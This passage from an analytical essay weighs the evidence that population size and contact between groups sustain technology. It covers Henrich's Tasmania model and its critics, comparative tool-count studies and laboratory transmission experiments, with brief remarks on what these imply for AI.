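In 2006, Read objected that learners cannot find and copy the most skilled person in a whole population. Henrich agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but said that it works against his conclusion. If learners can reach only the best person in their own band, N shrinks towards the size of the band, and skills erode sooner. In the extreme case, each learner has only one person to copy. That person's expected skill is just the population average, and the learner loses some of it in copying. The more people a learner can choose from, the better the teacher is likely to be. A large population therefore gets little benefit from its size if its members cannot compare one another's work.

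This defence creates another difficulty, because if the bands around Bass Strait had hardly mixed before the sea rose, isolation would not have changed N much. Henrich accepted this, but replied that foragers elsewhere pass techniques over long distances, and that prehistoric Tasmanians across some 15,000 square kilometres used natural glass from a single source. The glass is good evidence of contact within Tasmania, but not of contact with people on what became the mainland.

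Read also thought the model needs implausibly large values of α/β. Henrich answered with an imaginary archery school, where a grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. He set α at 120 and β at 20, a ratio of 6. The best student of each class becomes the next grandmaster. By Henrich's formula, the best of 1,000 students should score about 180, which is higher than the grandmaster's 150, so the school improves. If the class shrinks to ten, the best student should score only about 88, and the school declines.

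But the outcome in this example depends heavily on β. With β at 20, only about a third of the students would score between 20 and 40. If β were about 13, more than half would, but the best of 1,000 would then score about 127 on average, and the large school would decline too. Henrich did not measure α or β for any real craft, though he hoped that experimental archaeologists would. His model shows why a critical population could exist, but without those measurements we can't use it to estimate whether the number is a few dozen people or tens of thousands.

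### Are most copying errors harmful?

In Henrich's model, a group loses skill only if the typical copy is clearly worse than the original. Henrich granted that this may not hold for very simple skills, because people can improve on what they learned by noticing what works. Skill would then grow in a group of any size. He argued that people make the easy improvements within a few generations, and that most people can't work out the remaining ones alone. He based this on ethnographic reports and his own time among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. His argument is plausible for bows and canoes, but it depends on how people learn such things and may not hold for every kind of knowledge.

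Vaesen and colleagues objected that the argument treats a person's ability as fixed. Practice has a large effect on skill, so a group that has lost its most gifted members could spend more time training the rest. In the model, practice would reduce α. But a small group can only do so much extra training, because it has many crafts to keep up and limited time.

The exact shape of the curve matters less. Henrich found a similar threshold when he replaced the Gumbel distribution with a logistic one. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tried other distributions and concluded that Henrich's model largely held up. Andersson and Read still object that Henrich used the Gumbel distribution to describe both the best person in a large group and the results of individual copying. It is a natural fit for the best person, but they see no reason why the results of individual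 copying should follow it.

### What if people copy their parents or the majority?

Four years after that fairly favourable verdict, Vaesen and three co-authors rejected the model. They cited simulations in which the effect of group size depends on whom people copy. When everyone copies a parent of the same sex, or the most common way of doing things, size has no consistent effect on skill. When each learner copies someone at random, size matters only within a certain range. They added that people in small-scale societies seem to learn mainly from their parents, and that there is no evidence of any ancient society in which everyone copied the most skilled person.

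The simulations make sense, because in Henrich's equation a larger group helps only if learners pick out the best results to copy. When everyone copies a parent, a brilliant netmaker passes her improvements only to her own children.

Henrich had already considered parents in 2004. He assumed that a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. The equation then becomes:

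change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

He cited estimates that people learn between 5% and 80% of what they know from their parents. If the true figure is 80%, p is 0.2 and skill rises or falls at a fifth of the speed, but the critical population stays the same. Henrich and colleagues used this formula in their answer to the 2016 critique. The formula gives no change in skill when p = 0, so they argued that the simulations of parent-only learning merely confirmed a special case Henrich had already covered.

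This answer assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. Only then does the formula give no change at p = 0. If copying a parent is as unreliable as copying an expert, a society that learns only from parents loses skill whatever its size. In a society where some learners copy parents and others copy the best person, the critical population rises but stays finite. If a fifth of learners copy the best person, for example, a society five times larger has enough of them to maintain the skill by themselves, so the critical population is at most about 3,100 instead of 616. Henrich's claim that the threshold stays the same therefore fails, but his main claim that size matters still holds as long as some people copy the best.

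Copying the majority is a greater obstacle because it works against anything new. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, small improvements would never spread among people who mostly conformed, however useful the improvements were. But such people could hardly have developed elaborate tools. Henrich and colleagues argue that real learners combine strategies. For example, a young hunter might pick out the three best hunters he knows and then do what most of them do. They also cite three laboratory studies in which people could copy either successful people or the majority. In two, people preferred to copy the successful. In the third, individuals differed, but they copied the successful more often when some options clearly paid better than others.

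Both sides cite the same kind of fieldwork. Vaesen and colleagues describe a study of Siberian hunter-gatherers who learn first from their parents and later refine their skills in ways that include following the majority, copying successful people and experimenting. Henrich and colleagues think such studies show two stages of learning, in which people learn first from their parents and then from better performers. That reading seems fair, and two-stage learning is enough for the treadmill to work.

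But Powell, Shennan and Thomas had already published a model with two such stages in 2009, to explain the spread of more complex tools in the late Ice Age. In their simulations, people start with a parent's skill and may then learn from someone better, and larger populations again do better. Vaesen concluded in 2012 that this result, unlike Henrich's, did not hold up under other reasonable assumptions. Henrich and colleagues reply that later models, some of which include conformity and social networks, make similar predictions. The treadmill therefore remains a real possibility for human crafts, but this debate does not establish how strong it is in any particular society.

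### Is skill a single number?

Making a net takes both knowledge and physical technique, and Read thought the model covered only technique. Henrich replied that z, the model's measure of skill, includes both. He also showed that each can have its own equation, with separate terms for the gain from choosing good teachers and the loss from imperfect copying. Either knowledge or technique could then limit the craft.

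The step from skill to technology is harder to defend. Andersson and Read point out that the equation describes how well people perform a given skill, not how many tools they have or how complicated those tools are. To explain a shrinking toolkit, Henrich must also assume that people drop a skill once they perform it badly enough, and that a society's hardest skills are almost as difficult as its size allows. If they are much easier than that, the society can lose many of its members and still keep every tool.

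Vaesen and colleagues questioned whether people would drop a skill so readily. They imagined a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets until a disease kills some of its members, and only 90 a day afterwards. On Henrich's account, the group should switch to something simpler, such as fishing with hand lines. But it now has fewer people to feed, so it might well keep using nets. It might also store more food or trade for some.

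The effect of population also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) uses the economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which a thing is complex if its parts depend heavily on one another, and finds a much more limited role for population size. Population has a larger effect in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, where people make new inventions by combining old ones, and a small change in population has a disproportionately large effect on how many inventions they have. In Henrich's equation, by contrast, the effect grows only with the logarithm of population, so a tenfold increase in population raises the α that a group can sustain by only 2.3β.

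### Erosion and discovery

In Henrich's equation, imperfect copying lowers every group's average skill by the same amount, α, each generation. Discovery through many attempts raises it by β(0.577 + ln N), the only term that depends on the group's size, N. Isolated people copy as well as before but have fewer attempts to choose from, and the group loses skill once discovery no longer makes up for the copying losses.

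Better teaching could reduce erosion without making the group larger. If α fell to zero while β stayed the same, no group would lose skill, and 400 learners would improve about three-quarters as fast as 4,000. Exact copying, as when a computer copies a file, removes erosion but produces no new attempts, so any discovery has to come from something other than copying.

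## Do larger and better-connected societies have more technology?

On the treadmill model, a society with more people or more outside contact can maintain harder skills, so it should also have more technology. Anthropologists have tested this prediction across dozens of societies, mostly by counting tools. They use two counts that Wendell Oswalt devised in the 1970s: the number of different tools people use to get food and the number of distinct parts in those tools. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen.

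### Ten Pacific islands

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) studied islands because the sea limits contact between them, so an island's population should be close to the number of people who learn from one another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, they counted the tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time Europeans arrived. They also classified each society as having high or low contact with other islands.

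Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had 1,100 people, low contact and 13 tools averaging 3.2 parts each. Tonga had 17,500 people, high contact and 55 tools averaging 5.4 parts. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 tools averaging 6.6 parts, despite low contact.

*Poisson Regression* (2025), a statistics tutorial, reanalyses the figures for all ten islands. In its model, the number of tools rises roughly as population to the power of 0.26, so an island with ten times as many people has about 1.8 times as many tools. For an island of about 8,000 people, high contact goes with about a third more tools, as much as tripling the population would add. The plausible range for the effect of contact is 7% to 66% more tools.

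Even that range is probably too narrow, because the model allows for little variation beyond chance. The Trobriand Islands and Chuuk both had high contact and populations of 8,000 to 9,200, yet the Trobrianders had 19 tools and the people of Chuuk had 40.

With so few islands, one or two can change the result a lot. The correlation between population and number of tools, both on logarithmic scales, is 0.81 for all ten islands, 0.72 without Hawaii, and 0.52 without Hawaii and Malekula. Ten islands are enough to suggest that larger populations have more tools, but too few to estimate how many more. Population is also hard to separate from other things that vary with it, such as the variety of coasts and reefs on a bigger island.

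Better fishing gear can also feed more people, so tools may increase population as well as population increasing tools. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) calculated how quickly this could happen, assuming that a population grows by 1% a year when food is plentiful. If an invention doubles the number of people an island can feed, the population nearly reaches the new limit in about 460 years. People had lived on most of the ten islands for much longer than that. But Hawaii has thousands of times more land than Tikopia, one of the smallest islands in the sample, so fishing gear cannot be the main reason Hawaii had more people.

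### Hunter-gatherers and farmers

Among hunter-gatherers, population predicts toolkits poorly. The anthropologist Mark Collard and his colleagues have several times tested population against another explanation, the risk that food will run short. Where that risk is high, specialised tools are more worth making because they work better, and they usually have more parts. The team's first study covered 20 hunter-gatherer groups from several continents. Temperature and plant growth, the team's measures of risk, predicted the groups' toolkits, but population did not.

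Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013), in *Risk, mobility or population size?*, compared 85 groups in western North America. They scored each group on a list of 99 items and techniques, only 22 of which had to do with getting food. Each group had between 20 and 53 of the 99. Groups with less rain in the driest month had more technology (r = −0.37), as the risk explanation predicts. Larger groups had slightly less (r = −0.22), but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rainfall accounted for only about 13% of the variation, so most of the differences among these groups remain unexplained.

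*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further, stating that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools support the risk explanation. But Collard and colleagues describe an exception they had found in the Pacific Northwest. People on the inland plateau seem to have faced more risk than people on the coast, yet the two groups' toolkits did not differ as the explanation predicts.

The pattern reverses among people who farm or keep animals. *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012) found that none of its measures of risk predicted the toolkits of 45 such societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that population did predict toolkits in a sample of 40, accounting for 27% of the variation in the number of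 tools and 39% in the number of parts. Allowing for rainfall and temperature made almost no difference.

Nobody knows why farmers and hunter-gatherers differ. Collard and colleagues suggest that small hunter-gatherer groups may share information more freely, which would make up for their small size. They also suggest that population may start to matter only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest group in their first hunter-gatherer sample. The Pacific figures give some reason to doubt that threshold. Seven of the ten islands had fewer than 12,000 people, and even among those seven, larger populations tended to have more tools (r = 0.67).

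Specialisation could also explain the difference. Larger farming societies often have full-time smiths and carpenters, who can master harder techniques because they don't have to learn everything else. Vaesen and colleagues point out that this would produce more complex tools even though fewer people learned each craft. Neither Kline and Boyd nor Collard's team allowed for specialisation. If it is the cause, the farming societies support Hanson's argument about the division of labour more than Henrich's argument about copying. Henrich and colleagues reply that people specialise because their society has accumulated more knowledge than one person can learn, in which case treating specialisation as a separate cause would hide part of the effect of population. Both accounts fit the tool counts equally well.

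### Does a census count the right people?

In their 2016 critique, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population alongside at least one other possible cause. The study of Pacific islands and Collard's study of farmers and herders supported the population explanation, and the other six did not. Four found that only risk mattered, one found that both risk and mobility did, and one favoured a change in ecological and demographic conditions. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a similar, later count by Collard and several co-authors, who found that more than two-thirds of the tests up to then had failed to support the population explanation.

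Such counts give every study equal weight, regardless of quality. Henrich and colleagues objected that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another had not tested the idea. They also said the list left out supporting studies of languages and cities.

Their main objection is that the negative studies counted the people in each local group, not the effective population, which includes everyone who learns from one another. Collard's North American sample treats nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups as separate societies. But Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money, and baskets and bows had spread across much of the region. They say that comparing the sizes of such groups is like comparing American cities by the number of kinds of tools in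 each.

The population figures may also be wrong. Nearly all the negative studies took them from one book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared his figures for 15 groups in and around California with an earlier review that had kept only groups with actual counts. The two sources agreed on only one of the 15 groups. For example, Binford gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people, while the review gave them 3,900. Errors of this size would make a real relationship between population and technology hard to detect.

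Collard's team had tried to account for contact between groups in two ways. They controlled for whether each group had specialist traders and still found that population had no effect. They also found that neighbouring groups did not have similar numbers of items and techniques. Henrich and colleagues reply that two groups can have the same number of tools without sharing any of them, and that a study of many of the same peoples found that neighbours did share more tools. This seems right, because the number of tools a group has is a poor measure of how much it has borrowed. Controlling for specialist traders is a better test, but people can learn from their neighbours without traders.

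Collard and colleagues made a stronger reply in their study of farmers, which again used population estimates without adjusting for contact. This time, population did predict toolkits. Henrich and colleagues say that these societies were much larger and more distinct, with their own languages and territories, so a census came closer to the number of people who shared knowledge. That is plausible, but nobody had measured contact well in either sample. The Pacific islands also had outside contact. Collard and colleagues note that islanders made long voyages to visit and trade, while neighbours on a continent might keep useful techniques from their rivals.

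The negative results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that connected populations matter. But they do show that local population size predicts technology poorly among hunter-gatherers, who resemble the Tasmanians more than farmers do.

Dwight Read criticised the Pacific study on different grounds in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. He pointed to two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex tools even though only a few hundred people in each learned from one another. But one of these groups, the Inughuit, had lost the kayak and the bow. Their history supports both sides, because a few hundred people could maintain some elaborate equipment for generations but did not maintain all of it.

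Evidence from the last ice age is even harder to interpret. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to argue that more complex tools appeared when regional populations became dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates, in which Africa's population was shrinking when such tools appeared there, and Europe's was at a low point. These estimates differ too much to be a sound basis for either argument.

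### Kremer's separated regions

The economist Michael Kremer made a similar comparison between continents in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia) off from the Americas, and Australia off from Tasmania and Flinders Island. Kremer argued that if these regions had started with similar technology, the ones with more land would have had more people and should have advanced faster.

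His model starts from the fact that an idea, unlike a net, can be useful to everyone at once. Each person has the same small chance, π, of thinking of something useful, and everyone in the region can then use it. If A is the level of technology and p is population, then:

growth rate of A = πp

The second part of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. Output is A × p^α × T^(1−α), where T is land and α is between 0 and 1, so more people on the same land produce less each. Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. Better technology therefore leads to more people on each square kilometre, and leaves them no richer than before. If 1 − α is one-third, for example, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people. Together, the two parts give:

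growth rate of p = πp / (1 − α)

A region with ten times as many people therefore grows ten times as fast, and the gap keeps widening. The equation also implies that world population growth speeds up as population rises. Historical estimates roughly fit this until the 1960s, when growth began to slow, but the early figures are little more than guesses.

In Kremer's model, better technology leads to a larger population, so he could use population density as a measure of technology. His figures for about 1500 were roughly as follows.

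| Region | Land (million km²) | People | People per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 485 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 2.6 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 1.8 to 7.4 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | None | 0 |

These regions also ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World had iron, guns and ocean-going ships. The Americas had cities, farming and writing, but no iron smelting. Australians had no cities or metal, but they had spear-throwers and boomerangs, which Tasmanians did not. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

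The five regions are not independent cases, so the 1 in 120 chance of their falling into exactly this order if size did not matter overstates the evidence. Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island shared a history until the sea rose, and we can learn little about invention from the end of a tiny population on Flinders Island. The three large regions that remain would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Kremer's density range for Tasmania also includes the Australian figure, so density does not distinguish the two.

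Differences in environment also matter. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had most of the large animals that people could domesticate and many of the best wild cereals. Much of Australia is too dry to farm. Diamond also argued that crops spread more easily across Eurasia because it runs east to west, which gives distant places similar climates. This is partly an argument about contact, and it suggests that a region's shape can matter as well as its size.

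Reverse causation is less of a problem for Kremer than for the Pacific study because he could rank regions by land area. Better technology can increase a region's population, but it did not give the Old World more land than Australia. Land area is only a rough guide to population, though, because a square kilometre of desert supports far fewer people than a square kilometre of river valley.

Kremer's model formalizes Hanson's remark that smaller regions grew more slowly when they had little contact. The model has no term for forgetting, so technology in an isolated region improves slowly but never gets worse. Kremer's comparison therefore can't support the claim that isolation makes people lose technology they already have.

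### Keeping technology and adding to it

A tool count from a single date also can't show why a larger population has more tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes two possible reasons: a large population has more inventors, and each tool is less likely to disappear because more people know how to make it. The people of Malekula, for example, may have lost some fishing tools, or they may never have had more than 13.

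The evidence that larger and better-connected societies add more technology is stronger than the evidence that they keep more of it. Larger populations have more tools in the Pacific and in the farming societies Collard studied, and the large regions in Kremer's comparison had more advanced technology. Henrich and colleagues also cite research showing that larger cities produce more patents. But this research is weak evidence about isolation, because inventors move to larger cities and cities of every size can draw on the rest of the world's knowledge.

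The size of the effect is much less certain. In Kremer's model, a tenfold increase in population makes technology improve ten times as fast. In the Pacific, societies with ten times as many people had less than twice as many tools. The first figure is a rate of improvement and the second is a stock of tools, so they are not directly comparable, but the Pacific result gives no reason to expect technology to grow in proportion to population. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites earlier findings that music does not clearly change faster in larger populations, and that innovation today has not kept pace with the growing number of scientists. It also cites theoretical work in which how people are connected matters more than how many there are.

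Ryan Baldini (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. In his mathematical model, population size usually has little effect on the level of skill a society eventually reaches. The size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors matter more. A larger population can reach its eventual skill level sooner because it innovates more often, but the difference is small unless innovations are very rare.

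Few studies observe losses directly. Henrich and colleagues cite one that compared basic vocabulary in Polynesian languages and found that larger populations gained new words faster, while smaller ones lost old words faster. This is the clearest comparative evidence that small size increases loss. But lost words may be easier to replace than lost skills, because a language usually has another word for the same thing, while people who forget how to build a boat may have no substitute.

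They also describe a field study in Tonga by Adrian Bell (2015), who followed women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique and used their results to estimate α and β, the copying loss and the spread of skill in Henrich's model, for a real craft. The women's skill followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed, and the estimates suggested that the craft could decline if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had already lost this technique once. They stopped using it after Europeans arrived, so isolation was not the cause, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

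## What do controlled experiments on group size and contact show?

Tool counts from real societies leave it unclear what caused what. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people at random to larger and smaller groups. In some experiments, the same people play together for many rounds and watch one another. In others, called transmission chains, one set of people, counted as a generation, makes something and leaves, and a new set studies the results before making its own.

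### Arrowheads and fishing nets

*Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Ed Yong, 2013) describes a 2013 experiment in which the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first watched videos of someone making an arrowhead and a fishing net. In each of 15 rounds, a player then drew one or the other, and the computer scored the design by simulating its use. Players earned money for their points, and nets were harder to draw than arrowheads but could score higher. After each round, players saw their teammates' scores and could watch, step by step, how one of them had made his design.

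Most players' copies were worse than the original. In groups of 2 and 4, the arrowheads never improved and the nets became simpler over time. Groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowheads, maintained the quality of the nets, and were more likely to still be making nets at the end. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, so the benefit of size may level off.

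Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. They argued that with so many players, more of the large groups should have kept the net. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that in the last round a player had about an 80% chance of making an arrowhead instead of a net. If that chance is the same in every group, the probability that nobody makes a net is 0.8 to the power of the number of players, which is 64% for a pair, 41% for a group of four, 17% for a group of eight and 3% for a group of sixteen. The actual results were close to these figures.

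The reply answers the criticism that large groups did worse, but it also makes the benefit of size look modest. Players in larger groups were only slightly more likely to make nets, and that difference could be due to chance. A large group kept the net mainly because it was likely to include at least one person who still made it, and the others could learn from him. Derex said that, in theory, this is the main way size matters. In this game, though, a pair might have gained as much from watching the original video again as from having fourteen more teammates.

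### One teacher or five

Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues (2014) ran two experiments in which each learner had either one predecessor to learn from or five, in chains of ten generations. In the first, students tried to draw a symbol with complicated image-editing software and left instructions for the next generation. In the second, they learned to tie a difficult knot. As Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) summarise the results in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, the instructions got better and the symbols became more complex with five predecessors than with one. The knots were also more likely to survive.

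Learners who had five predecessors mostly copied the most successful one, much as Henrich's model assumes. Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether people also benefit from combining what several others know. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without the picture. Everyone started from scratch, but after the first generation each person could look at the unfinished puzzles of either one predecessor or three. Over four generations, people who saw three puzzles connected more and more pieces, while people who saw one did not improve. The study had only five chains of each kind, but its result is easy to explain. Three unfinished puzzles show more of the picture than one does, and they don't conflict with each other. Combining sources can also prevent information from being lost. In an earlier experiment that Kempe and Mesoudi cite, more of a written text survived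 when each person read two earlier versions instead of one.

These experiments compared larger and smaller groups of similar students. They show that having more people to learn from can help, but they didn't measure how much cleverer people would have helped, so they don't establish Henrich's claim to Yong that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, came closer to comparing the two by using both people and simple learning programs in a game of invention. They found that human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, although groups still made more complex things than lone players could make in the same time. Learning from others and reasoning well therefore both help, and someone who expects a much cleverer AI to need fewer colleagues can accept all of these results.

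### Paper planes

Two experiments with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen (2010) ran 30 chains of ten people each. Each person spent five minutes watching one, two or three others, depending on the condition, and five minutes folding a plane from one sheet of paper. They earned ten pence for each metre it flew. Flight distances rose along the chains when people watched one or two others, but not reliably when they watched three.

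The researchers did not conclude that extra teachers are harmful. To keep everyone's building time the same, they had to replace people faster in the larger groups. With three teachers, a newcomer replaced someone every 100 seconds, and a finished plane might disappear from the display before a learner had worked out how its maker had folded it.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues removed that time pressure in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). They tested 543 students, most of them in chains of eight generations. Each learner was shown one, two or four planes from the previous generation, along with the distance each had flown, and had a minute and a half to study each plane. Learners then folded their own planes with the earlier ones out of sight. In chains with one plane to study, the average distance rose by 1.21 metres over the eight generations.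 With two planes it rose by only 0.22 metres, and with four it fell by 0.23 metres. Neither of the last two changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

As the theory predicts, the larger groups' best first-generation plane flew further, and their planes varied more. The groups did not benefit from this because people who had looked at several planes copied them less faithfully. Fay and colleagues think four designs were too much to hold in memory at once, though they add that learners may also have mixed designs and made planes that were harder to copy. The copying loss is fixed in Henrich's equation, but here it apparently grew with the number of examples and cancelled the gain from having a better plane to copy.

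These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in three respects:

- **Choosing whom to study.** In the net and knot experiments, learners could pick out the most successful person and ignore everyone else. In the 2019 experiment, they had to look at every plane, including the bad ones.
- **Combining what others know.** Pieces from three jigsaws fit together. Half of one plane and half of another may fly worse than either, as Kempe and Mesoudi point out.
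- **Starting without help.** The first generation folded planes without seeing anyone else's, so later learners could probably fall back on what they already knew. Nobody could do this with an unfamiliar knot.

A craft such as boat-building resembles the net and knot tasks in two ways. Apprentices usually choose or are given one master, and few people could work out the craft alone. The plane experiments are therefore weak evidence against Henrich's account of Tasmania. But they do show that adding people helps only if learners can tell whose work is worth studying and have time to study it.

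### More people or more hours?

A larger group also puts in more work. In the arrowhead game, a pair made 30 attempts in 15 rounds and a group of sixteen made 240. Part of the apparent effect of group size could therefore come from the extra attempts, which one person could match by working longer.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 570 students and a game about building totem poles. Players start with six raw materials and combine up to four at a time. Most combinations produce nothing, but a few produce tools, which can lead to an axe, then logs, then carved and painted logs that earn points. The game records each player's successful recipes. Anyone who inherits the record can read the recipes but must make the items again.

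Some students played alone in four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others played for one session, either in a chain of four people or in a group of two or four who worked at the same time. As in earlier studies, groups of four scored higher than groups of two, and scores rose along the chains. But for the same total playing time, the students who came back alone did best. After 100 minutes, they were well ahead of both the chains and the groups of four.

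Returning players were faster because they had practised. By the fourth session, a returning player needed about 3 minutes to remake everything in the record, while the fourth person in a chain needed almost 9 minutes to remake fewer items. Groups also duplicated work. In a group of four, only 34% of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 45% in a pair. Stamina also mattered. People who played alone for 50 minutes without a break tried fewer combinations in the second half and did worse than those who split the time over two days.

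Derex and colleagues argue that societies are still useful because groups get around limits such as the length of a life. But their result weakens one inference from the earlier experiments. Sixteen people may do better than two because they have more hours between them. If so, a single learner that kept working and forgot nothing would need colleagues less than a person does. The game cannot show how far such a learner would get, since it has a fixed list of 142 discoveries and lasted less than two hours in total.

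### Why partial contact can beat full contact

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's work did worse than groups with less contact in a game about stopping a virus. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 turns of 25 seconds to mix a remedy from three ingredients, and earned money according to the total score. In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every turn. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's work. Each player then made one visit to another pair, in rotation, and returned to their own pair after three turns.

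The scoring explains what happened. Players start with six ingredients, which allow 56 remedies. The ingredients belong to two families, A and B, though players don't know this. Each family has ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10 points. A remedy that uses all three ingredients of one family scores double their sum, which is 48. Mixing the families halves the score, so the best mixed remedy gets only 28. Each of the two 48-point remedies also gives the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1, that allows better remedies. The best remedy with A1 leads to A2, and the best with A2 leads to A3. The B route works the same way. To get beyond A3 or B3, a player has to combine the two in one remedy.

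Suppose that someone in a fully connected group finds A1. The other five see the higher score, and players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns, so all six are soon looking for A2. To start on the B route, one of them would have to go back and make the 48-point B remedy, although remedies with A1 or A2 already earn far more. Nobody knows that B3 will be valuable later, so making the B remedy looks like a waste of money. On average, the fully connected groups made their best remedy by turn 35, halfway through the game.

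Pairs who cannot see one another may start differently and improve different remedies, so when a visitor arrives with A3, the hosts may have B3. In the experiment, seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients and then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. If contact made no difference, all seven successes would occur in partly connected groups only about once in 440 tries.

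Early in the game, the fully connected groups scored higher than the partly connected ones because every discovery reached everyone at once. Five partly connected groups also failed despite the separation. In three of them, all three pairs had happened to choose the same route. In the other two, pairs had started on different routes, but the visits came too soon, and the players who were behind switched to the visitors' better remedy and dropped their own unfinished route.

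The result depends on the design of the game, in which the two routes were equally good at first and progress on one did not help with the other until the end. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could leave it in one move. Technology is often more like the remedy game. A wheelbarrow, for example, combines a wheel with a lever, and somebody has to develop each part before anyone can put them together. But people also improve many things, such as the edge of a blade, along a single route, and fully connected groups then make faster progress.

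### How much separation is best?

Players in the remedy game could copy any recipe exactly, so an isolated pair lost no knowledge. Real groups of two would forget a great deal, so Derex and Boyd expected an intermediate level of contact to be best outside the laboratory. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) supported this with a computer model that included both the variety gained from isolation and the knowledge lost in small groups. In the model, a population of a given size accumulates technology fastest when it is partly connected. If it forms a single connected group, it keeps complex techniques but has too little variety to produce the most complex ones. If it is split into many small, isolated groups, it can't keep what it invents.

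Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated networks of different shapes and found a similar trade-off. Separate clusters helped people combine traits into valuable products, but the products spread more slowly and were more likely to die out. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* makes the same point about what Henrich and Muthukrishna call a "collective brain", a connected population seen as the unit that invents and remembers. Variety gives the population the most material for new ideas, but also makes it harder for its members to learn from one another.

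Migliano and colleagues (2020) asked whether real foragers live in networks of this kind. Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines wore small sensors that recorded who spent time near whom. The Agta live in families within camps, and people often move between camps. The researchers simulated the discovery of plant medicines on this network, with rules much like those of the remedy game, and found that inventions accumulated faster than in a fully connected network. Because the discoveries were simulated, the study shows that foragers have a suitable network, but not that it made them more inventive. Derex and Boyd had doubted that camps of the same people are separate enough to develop very different techniques, and thought the benefit was more likely to come from contact between different peoples.

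### From an hour to a thousand years

The remedy game lasted a little over half an hour, and the largest groups in any of these experiments had sixteen people, whereas Tasmania had thousands of people for thousands of years. We therefore can't apply the experiments' group sizes to real societies. Groups of eight were enough to maintain a drawing of a net that players had learned from a short video, but the critical size for a real net could be ten or a thousand times larger. Similarly, the benefit of size levelled off between eight and sixteen players, but that is little evidence of where it would level off in a society.

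The direction of an effect can depend on the task, as the experiments with planes and jigsaws show. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* accepts this and recommends that researchers vary the task to find out which features matter. The students in these experiments have also had years of schooling, and they stop when the session ends. None of the experiments lets a craft disappear because people no longer need it, as happened with pottery in Britain.

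The experiments are more useful for testing whether a proposed cause can work at all. Copying can degrade a skill, as in *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025), where errors built up as people passed knots along a chain. Small groups can lose a difficult skill while larger groups of similar people keep it, which supports the second premise of the argument from isolated societies. But nobody has tested whether this happens over centuries in a population of several thousand, and the plane experiments show that it doesn't happen with every skill.

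The experiments on contact weaken the argument. The six players in a partly connected group had no contact with anyone outside it, and neither did the players in a fully connected group. The partly connected players got further only because they worked apart for a while before exchanging results. An isolated population can therefore gain from variety within itself. These experiments support a need for some exchange among groups that have tried different things, which is a weaker requirement than contact with the whole world.

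## What does AI take from the world economy, and what happens when a country is cut off?

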